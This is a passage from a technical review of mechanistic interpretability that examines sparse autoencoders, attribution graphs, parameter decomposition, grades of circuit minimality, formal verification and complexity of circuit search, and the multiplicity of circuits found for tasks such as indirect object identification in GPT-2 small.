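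### Learned features and error terms

Another response to superposition is to learn new units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each direction v is a feature, f is how strongly it is active, b is a constant and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active features. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders on every layer of Pythia-70M, with 64 times as many features as the activation has coordinates. To build a circuit, they treated each feature and each error term at each word position as a node, estimated each node's effect on the output and kept the nodes whose effect was above a threshold.

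Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement. The table compares this with the results for neurons.

| Study | Unit | Model | Nodes in the circuit | Performance reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Learned features and error terms | Pythia-70M | under 100 | more than half |
| Marks and colleagues | Coordinates of outputs and of the residual stream | Pythia-70M | about 1,500 | half |
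| Arora and colleagues | Neurons inside MLP blocks | Llama 3.1 8B | about 200 | nearly all |

The first row makes the learned features look better than they should, because an error term counts as one node even though it is a whole vector with no known meaning. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely lowered the best performance their circuits could reach. They tested circuits only from layer 2 onwards, because the earliest layers respond to particular words that may not recur in the test sentences.

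The circuit they interpreted is smaller still. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", they set the threshold at 0.1 to keep the number of nodes manageable, and got 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21. The algorithm they inferred from it, in which the model detects whether the subject is singular or plural and carries that information past the intervening clause, therefore accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

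### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLP blocks with a trained cross-layer transcoder. Its features each read from the residual stream at one layer and help to imitate the outputs of the MLP blocks at that layer and all later ones. With up to 10 million features, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original 18-layer model on only half of the test prompts.

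To study a particular prompt, they therefore made two corrections. They added an error term wherever the transcoder's output differed from the real block's, and they froze the attention patterns and the rescaling steps at their values from the original run. The corrected version reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly. Its features also now affect one another linearly, so a feature's total input is a sum over the edges that lead to it:

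$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}, \qquad A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here a is the activation of the earlier feature s, and w is the total strength of its direct connections to the later feature t. The attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. The standard pruning settings remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduce the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. This typically leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

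The error terms force the exact match, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. These terms have no incoming edges, so the graph does not show what produces them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore test their graphs by changing features in the original model, and report that the effects mostly agree with the graph.

Freezing attention also hides part of the mechanism. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows almost no influence from "National". The researchers suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which a graph with frozen attention cannot show.

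The number of features in a graph depends partly on how researchers group them and on the size of the transcoder. Three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, and the researchers merged them into one box because only the initial D matters here. Larger transcoders tend to split broad features into narrower ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the size of their transcoders from about 4,000 features to 32,000, the number in use rose almost in proportion. At the extreme, a transcoder could have one feature for each training example. Every circuit would then contain a single feature and reveal nothing about how the model works.

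### Parameter components

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025) proposed dividing up the weights instead of the activations. Its method looks for components that add up to the network's weights, with only a few needed for any one input. The method was computationally demanding because every component was as large as the whole network. It also required the user to guess in advance how many components an input needs. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced later that year, removes both problems.

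SPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W^l \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c^l\, (V_c^l)^{\top}$$

Each term reads one direction from the layer's input (V) and writes one direction to its output (U). There can be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

For every input x, a small trained network gives each component a causal importance g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the component by a mask

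$$m_c = g_c(x) + (1 - g_c(x))\, r_c, \qquad r_c \in [0, 1]$$

where r is random. A component with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from nothing to full, and one with 0.5 can vary between half and full. If W′(x, r) stands for the masked weights and f for the network, the goal is that

$$f(x \mid W'(x, r)) \approx f(x \mid W) \quad \text{for every } r$$

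No one can test every r, so training minimises a sum of four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{min}}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l,i,j} \big(W^l_{ij} - \sum_c U^l_{ic} V^l_{cj}\big)^2$ makes the components add up to the original N weights.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} D\big(f(x \mid W'(x, r^{(s)})),\, f(x \mid W)\big)$ penalises any change in the output under S random draws of r, where D is a measure of difference such as the KL divergence. One draw per training step was enough.
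- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}}$ is the same penalty with only one layer masked at a time, which makes training less noisy.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{min}} = \sum_{l,c} |g_c^l(x)|^p$, with p above zero, pushes every importance towards 0. Without it, SPD could satisfy the other terms by rating every component as essential.

This comes close to a definition of a minimal sufficient set. SPD covers many settings of the other components, as Beckers's definition of sufficiency does and mean ablation does not. However, SPD varies them only between zero and their usual strength.

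The requirement to cover every combination also rules out the trivial solution of one component per training example, because on a given input the components for all the other examples would be partly switched on at random and would ruin the output. It also means SPD has to keep components that cancel each other. An ordinary search could discard such a pair, because removing both leaves the output unchanged even though removing either one alone changes it.

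In the four-component network, {A, B} and {C} are redundant because each is sufficient on its own. The last term of SPD's objective favours {C} because it has fewer components, so SPD would find a minimal sufficient set but leave out {A, B}, which was just as active.

SPD performs well on toy models with known mechanisms. It divides the pentagon model's W into five components, one for each column. In another model, 50 neurons compute 100 functions, each spread over many neurons. SPD finds 100 components in that model's input weights, one per function. A circuit for one function therefore needs only one input-weight component if the units are components, but many neurons if the units are neurons. The result still depends on β₃. If β₃ is too low, several components share one function, and if it is too high, the reconstruction gets worse.

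### Six components or 150

Random masks rarely produce the most damaging combination. The successor method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), also searches for masks that change the output as much as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to their four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Of about 10,000 components in use, an average of 205 mattered at each word position.

Those 205 are only roughly sufficient. With only them switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The decomposition also held up fairly well against a 20-step search for damaging masks but failed completely against a 160-step search.

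Most components in the attention layers have weight in several heads. Head 1 in layer 1 attends to the previous word most consistently, but the two components that seem to produce this behaviour also act in other heads. A circuit made up of only that head would include unrelated components and miss part of the mechanism.

The clearest evidence on minimality comes from a single prompt, "The princess lost", after which the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the fewest components that preserve this prediction when all other components are turned off, and found six. These form two paths. One carries the information that the princess is female to the next word, and the other detects the verb and promotes an object pronoun. With only these six components active, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. The same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

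When an adversary chose how strongly to switch on the components outside the six-component circuit, the probability of the answer fell below 0.0005. The six components can produce the answer, but they do not suppress the parts of the model that would predict something else. A circuit of 14 components, found with random masks, failed just as badly. A search with adversarial masks found a circuit of 150 components, and the probability then fell only to 0.443.

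It is debatable whether all 150 belong in an explanation. The intact model never runs with the mixtures that an adversary chooses, and Bushnaq and colleagues concede that a strict enough adversary can exploit random interference from circuitry that is practically inactive. They have not settled how much robustness to require, but they think any search that masks components without an adversary is likely to make circuits look too small. Edge Pruning and DiscoGP both search this way.

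## Degrees of minimality and the cost of proving them

Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the fewest components that would preserve one prediction and found 6 or 150, depending on the test. Neither search could rule out a smaller set that would pass the same test. What a proof of minimality has to show depends on the definition of "minimal". Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality and work out which algorithms reach each one.

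### Four grades in a six-component network

Their example is a network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0$$

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The network's output is the XOR of all six components. Equal values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is always x₂. Removing a component means setting it to 0, and a circuit is sufficient if it outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs. Of the 64 subsets of components, 16 are sufficient.

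| Grade | Requirement for a sufficient circuit | Example | Circuits that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | It has at least one component whose removal breaks it | {v₁, v₆} | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it is sufficient | {v₂, v₄} | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No sufficient circuit in the network has fewer components | {v₁} | 1 |

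The circuit {v₁, v₆} is only quasi-minimal, because removing v₁ breaks it but removing v₆ does nothing. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal, because removing any one component breaks it, but v₂ and v₃ can be removed together because they cancel. The circuit {v₂, v₄} works because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, and neither component works alone, but it is not the smallest circuit, since v₁ by itself gives the same result. Hadad and colleagues illustrate quasi-minimality with {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}, but that circuit is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five components changes the output on some input.

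Quasi-minimality is a very weak requirement. GPT-2 small cannot do IOI without its first MLP block, so if MLP blocks count as components, the whole model is a quasi-minimal circuit for the task. The minimality criterion of Wang and colleagues does not guarantee even local minimality, since a head can meet it even if removing that head affects performance only after other heads have been removed.

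### Difference-makers that the smallest circuit omits

In the full network, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ changes the output on some input, so each passes the but-for test on that input. For example, when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the output is 0, but removing v₂ leaves nothing to cancel v₃ and the output becomes 1. Yet the smallest sufficient circuit contains only v₁. A search for that circuit correctly excludes v₆, which is idle, but it also excludes v₂ to v₅, which affect the full network's output. The subset-minimal circuit {v₂, v₄} excludes even v₁.

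Because v₂ and v₃ always cancel, someone who only wants to know what function the network computes can ignore them. But editing v₂ will break the network unless the edit also changes v₃.

The result also depends on setting the excluded components to 0, which removes both members of a cancelling pair at once. If each excluded component instead takes its value from a different input, v₂ and v₃ no longer cancel, and a circuit needs all of v₁ to v₅ to give the right output every time. The smallest sufficient circuit grows from one component to five and now contains every difference-maker.

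### When greedy removal reaches a minimal circuit

In the XOR network, a greedy search such as ACDC, which tries one removal at a time, takes out v₆ and then gets stuck with the other five, whatever order it follows, because the only way to a smaller circuit is to remove several components at once. The problem is not peculiar to XOR. Hadad and colleagues describe a network with three hidden units that computes

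$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + x$$

for inputs between 0 and 1. Removing any one unit changes the output, but removing the two ReLU units together does not.

Three kinds of search differ in how many sufficiency tests they need. A binary search needs the fewest. It puts the components in order and finds a point where removing all the earlier ones preserves the behaviour but removing one more breaks it. This takes only about 8 tests for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but it guarantees only a quasi-minimal circuit. A single greedy pass takes 144 tests and does not guarantee local minimality, because a later removal can make a component redundant after the search has decided to keep it. Repeating the pass until no more components can be removed does guarantee local minimality, but can take up to 10,440 tests.

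None of these searches is sure to reach a subset-minimal circuit in general. A single greedy pass is, however, if the sufficiency test is monotonic. This means that adding components to a sufficient circuit never makes it insufficient:

$$C \subseteq C' \text{ and } C \text{ is sufficient} \;\Rightarrow\; C' \text{ is sufficient}$$

To see why this is enough, suppose the final circuit contains a smaller sufficient circuit that lacks some component c. When the search tested removing c, the remaining circuit still contained this smaller one, so by monotonicity it was sufficient. The search would therefore have removed c, which contradicts c being in the final circuit.

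In the network whose output fires if A and B are both on, or if C is on, a sufficient set stays sufficient when components are added. Greedy removal ends at {A, B} or {C}, depending on the order in which it removes components. Both sets are subset-minimal, but only {C} is cardinally minimal. In the XOR network, adding a component can make a sufficient set insufficient. When the excluded components are 0, {v₁} is sufficient but {v₁, v₂} is not.

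Ordinary tests on language models can also fail to be monotonic. In IOI, Wang and colleagues found that the logit difference rose sharply when they replaced either negative name mover's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a copy of the sentence containing three random names. Their naive 13-head circuit, which omits these heads, differed from the full model's logit difference by only 0.1, while the 26-head circuit that contains it differed by 0.46. With a tolerance of 0.2, the 13 heads would be sufficient, the 26 heads would not be, and the whole model would be.

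*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports a similar case in a circuit for off-by-one addition, where the correct answer is the ordinary sum plus one. Adding six heads to the circuit raised its faithfulness from 78% to 89%, but adding a seventh lowered it to 82%. A researcher who required 85% would accept the circuit with six extra heads and reject the one with seven.

The problem is worse when a researcher tests a circuit on a single input. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains that a small circuit may compute a very different function from the full model and still happen to agree with it on that input. Adding edges can then make the circuit match the model better on inputs in general but worse on the one tested.

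### Designing a monotonic test

Hadad and colleagues make the test monotonic by making it stricter. The circuit must stay within the tolerance for every input in one region, and for any activations that the excluded components could have on inputs from a second region that includes the first. Beckers's definition of sufficiency includes a similar requirement. When the researcher adds a component to the circuit, that component computes its own value instead of taking arbitrary ones, so the circuit has fewer ways to fail the test.

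This argument works only if the test already allowed the value that the component computes, in combination with everything else. Hadad and colleagues therefore require the possible activations to be "closed under concatenation", which means that for any activations one group of components can have and any that another group can have, some single input must produce both.

The XOR network violates this condition because v₂ and v₃ are always equal. If the excluded components all take their values from a single other input, {v₁} passes the test because the rest still cancel, but {v₁, v₂} fails.

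Taken literally, the condition is also too strong for any ordinary multilayer network to meet, because the first layer's activations determine the second layer's. No input can combine the first-layer activations of one image with the second-layer activations of another unless the second layer responds to both images in the same way. The test may still be monotonic for a particular network, but the theorem does not guarantee it. A researcher could instead let each excluded component vary independently over a range wide enough to cover anything it might compute. That would make the test monotonic, but it would include many mixtures that never occur in the intact network, and it could make the smallest circuit larger but not smaller.

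### Blocking sets and the smallest circuit

Even with a monotonic test, greedy removal may end at {A, B} and miss the smaller circuit {C}. To prove that a circuit is the smallest, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal leaves no sufficient circuit. In the four-component network, the minimal blocking sets are {A, C} and {B, C}. These are also the actual causes of the output under Halpern's modified definition.

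Every sufficient circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, because otherwise removing that set would leave the circuit intact. Conversely, if the test is monotonic, any set that contains at least one member of every blocking set is sufficient. If it were insufficient, the components outside it would form a blocking set, and it would contain none of them.

The smallest sufficient circuit is therefore the smallest set that shares a member with every blocking set, which computer scientists call a minimum hitting set. C belongs to both {A, C} and {B, C}, so {C} is the smallest sufficient circuit. Conversely, the smallest sets that share a member with both minimal sufficient circuits, {A, B} and {C}, are the blocking sets {A, C} and {B, C}.

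Their algorithm uses this relation as follows.

1. Remove each component from the full network in turn, and record it as a blocking set if the behaviour breaks.
2. Compute the minimum hitting set of all the blocking sets found so far.
3. Test whether that hitting set is a sufficient circuit. If it is, no smaller one exists.
4. If it is not, return to the first step with pairs of components, then groups of three and so on, skipping any group that contains a known blocking set.

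In the four-component network, removing any one component doesn't stop the output, so the first round finds nothing. The second round finds {A, C} and {B, C}, and one test confirms that their minimum hitting set, {C}, is sufficient. If the researcher stops early, the size of the latest minimum hitting set is still a lower bound on the size of any sufficient circuit. Finding a minimum hitting set is hard in general, but specialised solvers can often do it quickly.

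All of this depends on monotonicity. In the XOR network with excluded components set to 0, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks the output. The algorithm would therefore record each of the five as a blocking set and return all five as the smallest circuit, although {v₁} alone is sufficient.

### Certifying circuits on image networks

No one can test every input in a continuous region one by one, so Hadad and colleagues used a verifier. This is a program that tries to prove that no input in a given region can make a network produce a forbidden output. Theirs, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds on the outputs and splits the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. They joined each circuit to a copy of the full network and had the verifier check that

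$$|f_C(z) - f_G(z)| \leq \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z - x\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$$

Here x is an image and z is any image that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel. For a classifier, f_C and f_G are the logits that the circuit and the full network assign to the correct class, and δ is the tolerance.

The experiments covered three image classifiers and TaxiNet, a network that estimates control values for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of the runway. The components were neurons in the network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and convolutional filters in the other networks. Each circuit had to work for a batch of three images, with everything outside the circuit set to zero. One version of greedy removal tested only those images, and the other also required a proof for all nearby images. The table gives averages, and "robust" means the verifier could prove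 the circuit stayed within the tolerance for all nearby images.

| Network | Components | Sampled: size | Sampled: robust | Sampled: time | Certified: size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
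| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the certified circuits were robust, since the search never removed a component without a proof. On MNIST, they had about three more neurons on average than the sampled circuits and took roughly 2,000 times as long to find. The certified circuits mostly contained the sampled ones plus extra neurons. On average, 4.1 neurons appeared only in the certified circuit for a batch and 0.8 only in the sampled one. Testing on samples apparently misses some components that matter only when the image changes slightly.

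These proofs show that the circuits are sufficient, but not that they are minimal. A test that sets excluded components to zero is not necessarily monotonic, so a certified circuit may contain a much smaller one that also passes the test.

Circuit sizes also depend on the standard the researchers set, and a verifier cannot determine which standard is right. Raising ε from 0.005 to 0.05 increased the average size of certified MNIST circuits from 14.5 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. Relaxing δ from 0.5 to 3 reduced it from 22.0 to 12.3.

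In another experiment, Hadad and colleagues let the excluded neurons take any activations that nearby images would give them. The certified MNIST circuits averaged 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for circuits found by greedy removal with excluded neurons set to zero. Only 58% of the greedy circuits passed the new test. The stricter search could find smaller circuits because a neuron whose activation comes from a nearly identical image still carries most of its normal information, which leaves the circuit less to compute. As ε approaches zero, the excluded neurons return to their original activations, and even an empty circuit passes. The circuits shrank accordingly, from 23.2 neurons at an ε of 0.05 to 11.3 at 0.005.

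The search for the smallest circuits required both kinds of robustness on each of 50 MNIST images, tested separately. The input could vary by up to 0.01 per pixel, and the excluded activations could come from images that varied by up to 0.012. An empty circuit passed in one case, which the results exclude. There are 6,579 ways to remove up to three of the 34 neurons, so each image could require thousands of proofs, which ran 14 at a time.

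For some images, the hitting set was itself a sufficient circuit, or greedy removal reached the lower bound. No circuit was smaller than its lower bound, as the theory predicts for a monotonic test. This is limited evidence of monotonicity, because greedy removal and the lower bound also agree in the XOR network, where both give five components but the true minimum is one.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are nearly 498,000 ways to remove up to three of them. The proofs themselves are the larger obstacle. Verifiers can now handle image networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain difficult to verify.

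### How hard the search is in general

Even with faster verifiers, choosing among so many subsets would still be difficult. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard such choices are in principle for multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), treating each neuron as a component. Transformers contain MLP blocks, so the results also bear on searches for circuits of neurons in language models.

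Most of the problems studied are NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

| Problem | For one given input | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most k neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
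| Find at most k neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Check that removing any k neurons from a given set leaves the output unchanged | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | easy | open |

An NP-complete problem is NP-hard, but a proposed solution is easy to check. For a single input, checking a circuit only requires running it. Checking that a circuit matches the model on every possible input is itself hard, so the search moves up to Σ₂ᵖ, a class computer scientists believe is harder still. The coNP problems are similarly hard, but for them a counterexample is easy to check.

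Adolfi and colleagues argue that the gap between one input and all inputs partly explains why circuits that pass tests on a dataset often fail outside it. The low robustness of the sampled circuits in the image networks fits this explanation.

One of their proofs shows where the difficulty comes from. It can be illustrated with a network that has one neuron for each person in a group and one for each pair who know each other. A pair's neuron is active only if both people's neurons are active, and the output fires if at least six pair neurons are active. If the full network's output fires, a circuit of 12 neurons can reproduce this only if it consists of the input, the output, the neurons for four people and the neurons for the six pairs among them. All six pair neurons exist only if the four people all know one another, so finding the circuit means finding four such people. This is easy for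 four people, but nobody knows a fast method when the number required can grow with the size of the group.

The network in this proof has only four layers, so the problem is hard even for shallow models. It also remains hard when the search is restricted to small circuits. Trying every set of k neurons in a network of n takes on the order of nᵏ tests, and the proof makes it unlikely that any algorithm can limit the explosive growth in running time to k alone. Under standard assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of approximation. For example, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

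Other problems are easy. Finding a quasi-minimal circuit for a given input takes only a logarithmic number of tests. The same method finds a quasi-minimal set of neurons to patch. Patching this set produces a target output, and the set contains at least one neuron whose restoration would undo the effect. It is also easy to find neurons that are strongly active on one set of inputs and not on another. Checking whether a behaviour survives the removal of neurons is manageable if the researcher considers only a few candidates, since ten neurons have 1,024 subsets. Adolfi and colleagues left open whether it is hard to find a subset-minimal circuit of any size. If the test for a given input is monotonic, a single greedy pass finds one.

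ACDC runs in polynomial time, so Adolfi and colleagues consider it unlikely to solve the hard versions of the problem but well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. They think this helps explain why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts and why its results vary so much between tasks and settings.

These results concern the worst case, so a particular trained network may still be easy to analyse, and it may still be possible to prove that a particular circuit is the smallest. The search for a quasi-minimal circuit is easier even though it chooses from the same 2ⁿ subsets, so the number of subsets alone does not make a problem hard. Even an NP-complete problem may be manageable in practice. For example, a researcher can translate the search for a small circuit on a given input into SAT, a logic problem that solvers often handle well.

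Trained networks might also have structure that makes small circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence is against this, because existing algorithms often return unfaithful or oversized circuits. That evidence is indirect, since an algorithm can do badly even on an easy problem. Redundancy could help, because a search is more likely to find a sufficient circuit if the network contains many of them. But each of those circuits would be a rival explanation of the same behaviour.

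## Different sufficient circuits for the same behaviour

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions leave only one possible set of parameter values. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in a similar sense. They fixed a behaviour and a standard for valid explanations, then counted the explanations that met it, using networks small enough to check every candidate.

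### Counting the circuits in a small network

For their main example, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output to compute XOR. Its 18 connections have 262,144 possible subsets. They ran each candidate circuit without the rest of the model and called it perfect if it made no mistakes on the test data. They found 85 perfect circuits.

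A circuit shows where a computation happens, but someone still has to work out what its neurons compute. The researchers tried to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by dividing its activations into a range that stands for 0 and a range that stands for 1. There can be several ways to do this. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It acts as an OR gate if the boundary lies between 0 and 1, and as an AND gate if the boundary lies between 1 and 2. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

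They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and searching the network for neurons that could represent each gate. They scored each mapping by its interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of activation swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. They found 159 minimal mappings with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm. Across both directions, a network with six hidden neurons had 45,702 valid explanations. Most were incompatible because they involved different gates or placed the same gates in different neurons.

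As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These figures exclude networks for which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. The researchers trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute up to six gates in parallel. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, with no clear change after that. The researchers had expected networks computing more gates to use their activations more efficiently, which would leave less room for alternative explanations. Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so it is hard to predict which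 effect would dominate.

In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers searched only the last few layers, which have three neurons each and a single output, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any of these can continue a valid circuit from the earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many.

These counts are too low in some ways, partly because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the components when they compared network sizes. They are also inflated, because a circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right answers, even if its output values differed from the network's, and XOR has only four combinations of inputs apart from the added noise. The 85 circuits also did not have to be minimal, so some may consist of a smaller perfect circuit plus unused components. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks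 differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales has to show why.

Researchers have also reached conflicting explanations without an exhaustive search. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two teams that studied the same model on the same algorithmic task. Their explanations both appeared valid but proposed inconsistent mechanisms.

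### Two IOI circuits with few edges in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They first found a circuit R with DiscoGP, which learns a mask over the model's edges. They then repeated the search with an added penalty for reusing the edges of R:

$$L_{\text{overlap}}(R) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

The symbols mean the same as in DiscoGP's sparsity term. The penalty rises with every edge of R that the search keeps, so the search avoids those edges where possible.

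For indirect object identification (IOI), the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With every other edge set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in every test sentence. The circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either one, while two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks and subtasks, the overlap was between 5% and 11%. The penalty accounts for part of the difference, because two IOI circuits from runs without it, with different random starting points, overlapped by 18.5%.

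The two circuits share most of their components but connect them differently, so they look much more alike when compared by components than by edges. Each uses about 70% of the components in the graph, and the overlap is 64%, compared with about 54% for random sets of those sizes.

Chen and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their conclusion that several circuits for the task are active during normal operation, unlike backup heads, which matter mainly after an ablation. If the two circuits were independent, the second could still do the task after the first was removed. But when they removed the first circuit, the model's accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. Either the second circuit depends on the 96 edges it shares with the first, or other parts of the model interfere with it. The second circuit works when the rest of the model is zeroed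 out, but this does not show that it works alongside the first in the intact model.

They also ran the search for IOI 20 times, producing circuits that averaged 99.6% accuracy and about 930 edges. Together the circuits contained 7,382 different edges, but only 11 appeared in all 20. The researchers see this as evidence against a common core. However, 20 random sets of that size would be extremely unlikely to have even one edge in common, and those 11 edges alone were enough to produce the right name more than 90% of the time.

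How much the circuits differ depends on what the search has to preserve. When Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning and required circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 34%. When the circuits only had to perform the task, the figure was 6.4%. The researchers suggest that the stricter requirement keeps edges unrelated to IOI. But the result also means that circuits can differ more when the behaviour is defined narrowly.

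### Why a large model might contain many circuits

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for expecting such alternatives. Suppose that keeping an edge e shifts the model's output by a fixed amount s_e, whatever other edges the circuit keeps. The total shift for a circuit C is then

$$S(C) = \sum_{e \in C} s_e$$

The number of circuits grows exponentially with the number of edges, but the summed effects of their edges all fall within a limited range. If this range is divided into cells of width δ and there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must fall into the same cell, so their effects differ by at most δ. If a cell contains enough circuits, some pair of them must also have few edges in common. Small differences in the logits do not change the model's answers if the top answer leads by a large enough margin.

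The argument leaves out the model's rescaling steps and assumes that the effects of edges add up, although ablating one component often changes the effect of another. The proof also assumes, without showing it, that the circuits' outputs stay close to the full model's. Two circuits in the same cell must resemble each other, but both could give the wrong answers.

The counting condition is also hard to meet, because each additional prompt multiplies the number of cells. The proof counts one edge per head or MLP block, giving 156 edges for GPT-2 small. If the largest single shift equals δ and each prompt contributes one logit difference, the condition can hold for only about 20 prompts. The proof therefore shows how alternative circuits could arise but does not guarantee them for a realistic dataset. The evidence for them comes mainly from the experiments.

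### A three-edge circuit for IOI

Chen and colleagues started from the 11 shared edges and searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task. They found a chain of three edges. The first runs from the input to the first MLP block, the second from that block to the value input of head 10.7, and the third from that head to the output. With all other edges set to zero, the chain chooses the right name 86.7% of the time.

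Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers in the circuit that Wang and colleagues published, where it lowers the score of the right name. The chain's wiring suggests how the head could help here. Its query and key inputs receive nothing, so it has no basis for attending to one word more than another. If it attends evenly to all words and lowers the score of every name it attends to, it will lower the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once. The chain would then solve IOI by counting names, making it a sufficient circuit that reveals little about how the intact model does the task.

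The researchers also removed these edges from the full model and left everything else running.

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The model still performs the behaviour when any one edge is removed, but not when any two are. Halpern's modified definition would count each pair as a cause of the model's success on sentences where removing both edges makes it fail.

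This pattern is unexpected for a chain, because one cut should stop it as completely as two. Once head 10.7 can no longer write directly to the output, its value input can affect the output only through the few components after it. Yet cutting that input as well lowers accuracy by 68 percentage points, which the chain's structure does not explain. Repeating the test with activations from other sentences instead of zeros would show whether the effect depends on zeroing the edges.

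The 31% is also surprisingly low. Chance is 50%, because the test only compares the probabilities of two names, although Chen and colleagues call 31% close to chance. The model prefers the wrong name in more than two-thirds of the sentences, so it must still have information that distinguishes the names. The ablation may leave intact the parts of the model that promote repeated words, which would favour "John". The low score could therefore come from a changed balance between parts of the model that favour different names, and it does not show that the missing edges carried the information needed to tell the names apart.

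When the researchers barred the search from using any of the three edges, it could not find an IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. It did find accurate circuits after they split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names, and they conclude that the three edges are indispensable only when IOI is treated as a single task. However, splitting the sentences makes the task easier, because the right answer is always the first name mentioned in one group and always the second in the other. A circuit could get every answer in a group right by relying on position, without detecting which name occurs twice.

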